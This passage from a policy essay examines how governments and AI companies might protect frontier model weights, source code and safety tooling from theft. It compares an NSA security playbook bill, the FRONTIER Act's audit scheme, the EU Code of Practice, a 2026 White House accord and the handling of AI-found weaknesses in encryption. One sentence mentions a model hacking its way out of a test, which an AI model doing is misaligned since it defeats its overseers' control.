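The NSA has the best information about foreign attackers. Its AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, has published advice on deploying AI systems securely, including how to protect weights. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young, would require the center to write a security playbook. According to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, the playbook would cover theft of weights, insider threats, espionage and supply chain weaknesses. The NSA would have to consult developers, national laboratories, CAISI and several other agencies.

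The playbook would be most useful in two versions. A public one could help suppliers and small developers, and a classified one for the leading companies could describe methods that the NSA has seen foreign intelligence services use. Neither would be binding, so the playbook would work best as the basis for rules set by another institution.

Secrecy has already made US policy hard to follow. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary government review of models within 30 days of release (The Record, *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*). It also asked for strong protections for government access, including against insiders. The NSA, NIST and other agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify (Mondaq, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan,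 2026) reports that smaller labs are unhappy that the White House hasn't published the framework.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify, because a company can't follow rules it hasn't seen.

### Congress and licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill discussed earlier, would combine binding rules with private auditors. The July text has two kinds of audit:

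1. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework.
2. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also hire an organisation that the Commerce Department had licensed. It would judge whether the framework was good enough, at least every six months, and send its report to the government and the company at the same time.

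The second audit matters more for security, because a company could follow a weak plan perfectly. But both audits would probably miss much of the material that leaks, because the bill requires the framework to cover the security of "nonpublic model weights" and doesn't mention source code or safety tooling. It lets companies black out their "risk-prevention mechanisms" in public reports, so its drafters evidently saw that these details are sensitive.

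To discourage lenient audits, the bill would ban payments that depend on the result of the annual audit, and the government could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. The organisation could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, which gives it a good reason to report problems in writing.

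Brundage and colleagues would go further. They propose standard contracts to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body the US created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. They define four levels of assurance. Today's audits reach the first at best, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

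The bill would also take a long time to work. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the rules, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Even if Commerce licensed the first organisation as soon as the rules were ready, very large developers could wait until late August 2028 to hire one. By then, open-weight models would probably have overtaken anything a thief could steal today.

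### The EU AI Office and international bodies

The EU already has binding security rules. Its AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Code of Practice explains how. Companies that sign it must decide which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They must then choose defences to match, and the Code gives detailed examples for unreleased weights:

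- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt the weights, and limit which people and programs can reach them
- screen staff who could get access
- have outsiders review and attack the defences

An earlier draft of the Code set RAND's level 3 as a minimum. The final version lets each company set its own goal, which makes it easier for a company with modest defences to comply.

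The security commitment also stops applying to a model once it is less capable than an open-weight model. This is sensible in principle, since guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. But open-weight models catch up more slowly in hacking than in general abilities. The AI Office should make clear that a model must also fall behind in its dangerous abilities before the commitment ends. Otherwise, a company could argue that its duty had ended while its model was still unusually good at hacking.

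The AI Office can impose large fines, but it has no intelligence service of its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act relies heavily on industry to regulate itself and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. The article is about AI agents, but judging whether a data centre could resist a spy agency also takes scarce expertise.

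International bodies have the widest reach but the least power to enforce norms. In 2023 cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines for developers on protecting their models, data, prompts, software, logs and assessments of dangerous abilities. The guidelines are among the few to cover weights, code and safety tooling together, but they are voluntary and give little detail on each. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, leading AI companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, over which US and EU authorities would normally have little influence.

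| Rules or guidance | Weights | Source code | Safety tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-country guidelines (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST software guidance (2024) | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes, in detail | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| White House Accord (2026) | No | No | Companies promise to have it, but not to guard it |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Yes | No | Companies may keep it out of public reports |
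| NSA playbook (bill) | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

### Voluntary rules or mandatory minimums?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the work.

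These promises are mainly about how models behave, so they would cover a model that hacks its way out of a test but not a person who steals the model. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither company signed, even though both run other developers' models in their data centres.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, according to the Associated Press. But prosecutors usually act long after the files have been taken, as the Ding case showed.

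Elon Musk described the accord as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only themselves, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could announce clean audits after very different tests.

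Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year, about three months after signing. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They could add protection for weights and safety tooling to those standards without waiting for Congress.

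Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objects to relying on voluntary standards. Ten other House members made a related argument in a bipartisan letter about the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that the country couldn't rely on companies' risky testing or on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that Amodei, an Anthropic executive, and Senator Mark Warner both support mandatory safety tests, though these would measure a model's dangers, not how well its developer protects it.

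The case for mandatory security is stronger than the case for many other AI rules, because a thief needs to find only one careless company. Suppose six developers have equally dangerous models. Five each have a 1% chance of having their model stolen in a given year, and the sixth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 24%. If the five careful companies halve their risk, the overall chance falls only to about 22%. If a legal minimum instead cuts the sixth company's risk to 5%, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

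Voluntary rules tend to attract the companies that need them least. The law could set the goal, such as resisting criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, and leave the methods to guidance that a technical agency updates every few months. This would keep much of the speed of voluntary rules.

### Secret discoveries about encryption

Events in late 2026 tested whether companies and officials could decide together about secrecy. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials asked them to pause and that some feared China would steal the work. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped in October and the other two in November, but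 VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had stopped.

On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption but didn't say which methods had become weaker. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses.

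The agencies did some of this well. They kept the details private and gave defenders something useful to do when they announced the problem. But they haven't explained who decided when to warn the public, or how long the secrecy could have lasted. The vague warning also left people to guess at the details, and Wheatley links the news to a fall of more than 20% in the price of bitcoin.

Keeping such discoveries secret is harder than protecting weights. A mathematical argument may be only a few pages long, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't stop a thief from taking it. The companies holding these discoveries reportedly had security at or just below RAND's level 3.

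The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for this research and to see new findings first. Clearances could exclude foreign employees from work they had started, while researchers in other countries carried on. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest, since it both protects American encryption and breaks other countries'. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency.

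Anthropic handled a related discovery better. A few days earlier, it had published research on a newer type of encryption after showing the results to outside cryptographers as well as the government. A permanent panel of outside cryptographers could advise on each discovery and set a publication date. The NSA could ask for more time, but it would have to persuade the panel, whose members would not work for the agency.

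### Three ways to divide the work

These institutions could share the job in several ways.

| | Technical standards | Enforcement | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One federal office | Commerce Department | Commerce Department and Attorney General | Commerce Department |
| Three separate bodies | CAISI, with intelligence from the NSA | A regulator that licenses auditors | An independent reporting centre |
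| Industry body with a government backstop | Developers, with government approval | Industry inspectors first, then a regulator | The industry body |

The first arrangement is closest to the FRONTIER Act. Companies would know whom to call, and officials could use each incident to improve the rules. The main objection is that too much would depend on one office. An administration that disliked regulation could weaken the whole arrangement by appointing an uninterested Under Secretary, and a single break-in could expose both the incident reports and the audits.

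The second arrangement has a precedent in aviation. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI developers might similarly be more willing to report near misses to a body that can't fine them. For example, a developer might report that a contractor's account could have been used to copy the weights, but wasn't.

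But three bodies could easily lose time in an emergency, and the regulator might not learn that a company kept making the same mistake. The reporting centre should therefore send confirmed thefts to the regulator immediately and keep only near misses confidential. It should also tell the regulator if a company repeatedly fails to fix a serious weakness.

The nuclear industry offers a model for the third arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators set up an institute whose inspectors, including staff from other plants, visit and rate each site. Peer inspection is a serious check there because poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance costs and the government can still shut the plant down. But power companies mostly serve different regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers study their defences.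 AI developers could also write the standards to keep out smaller competitors, as the steel companies tried to do.

The second arrangement looks best for the US, because it keeps incident reports away from the body that issues fines, and it uses the NSA's intelligence without giving the NSA control. But it would be the slowest to build. Congress could start with the Commerce Department and require it to move the reporting centre to a separate agency within two years.

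None of these arrangements would have much effect abroad without cooperation from other governments. The US and the EU could agree to accept the same security audit, so that a developer wouldn't have to show its defences to two sets of inspectors. European officials might reasonably refuse to rely on auditors that only the US could punish, so the EU's AI Office would need the right to question those auditors and reject a poor audit.
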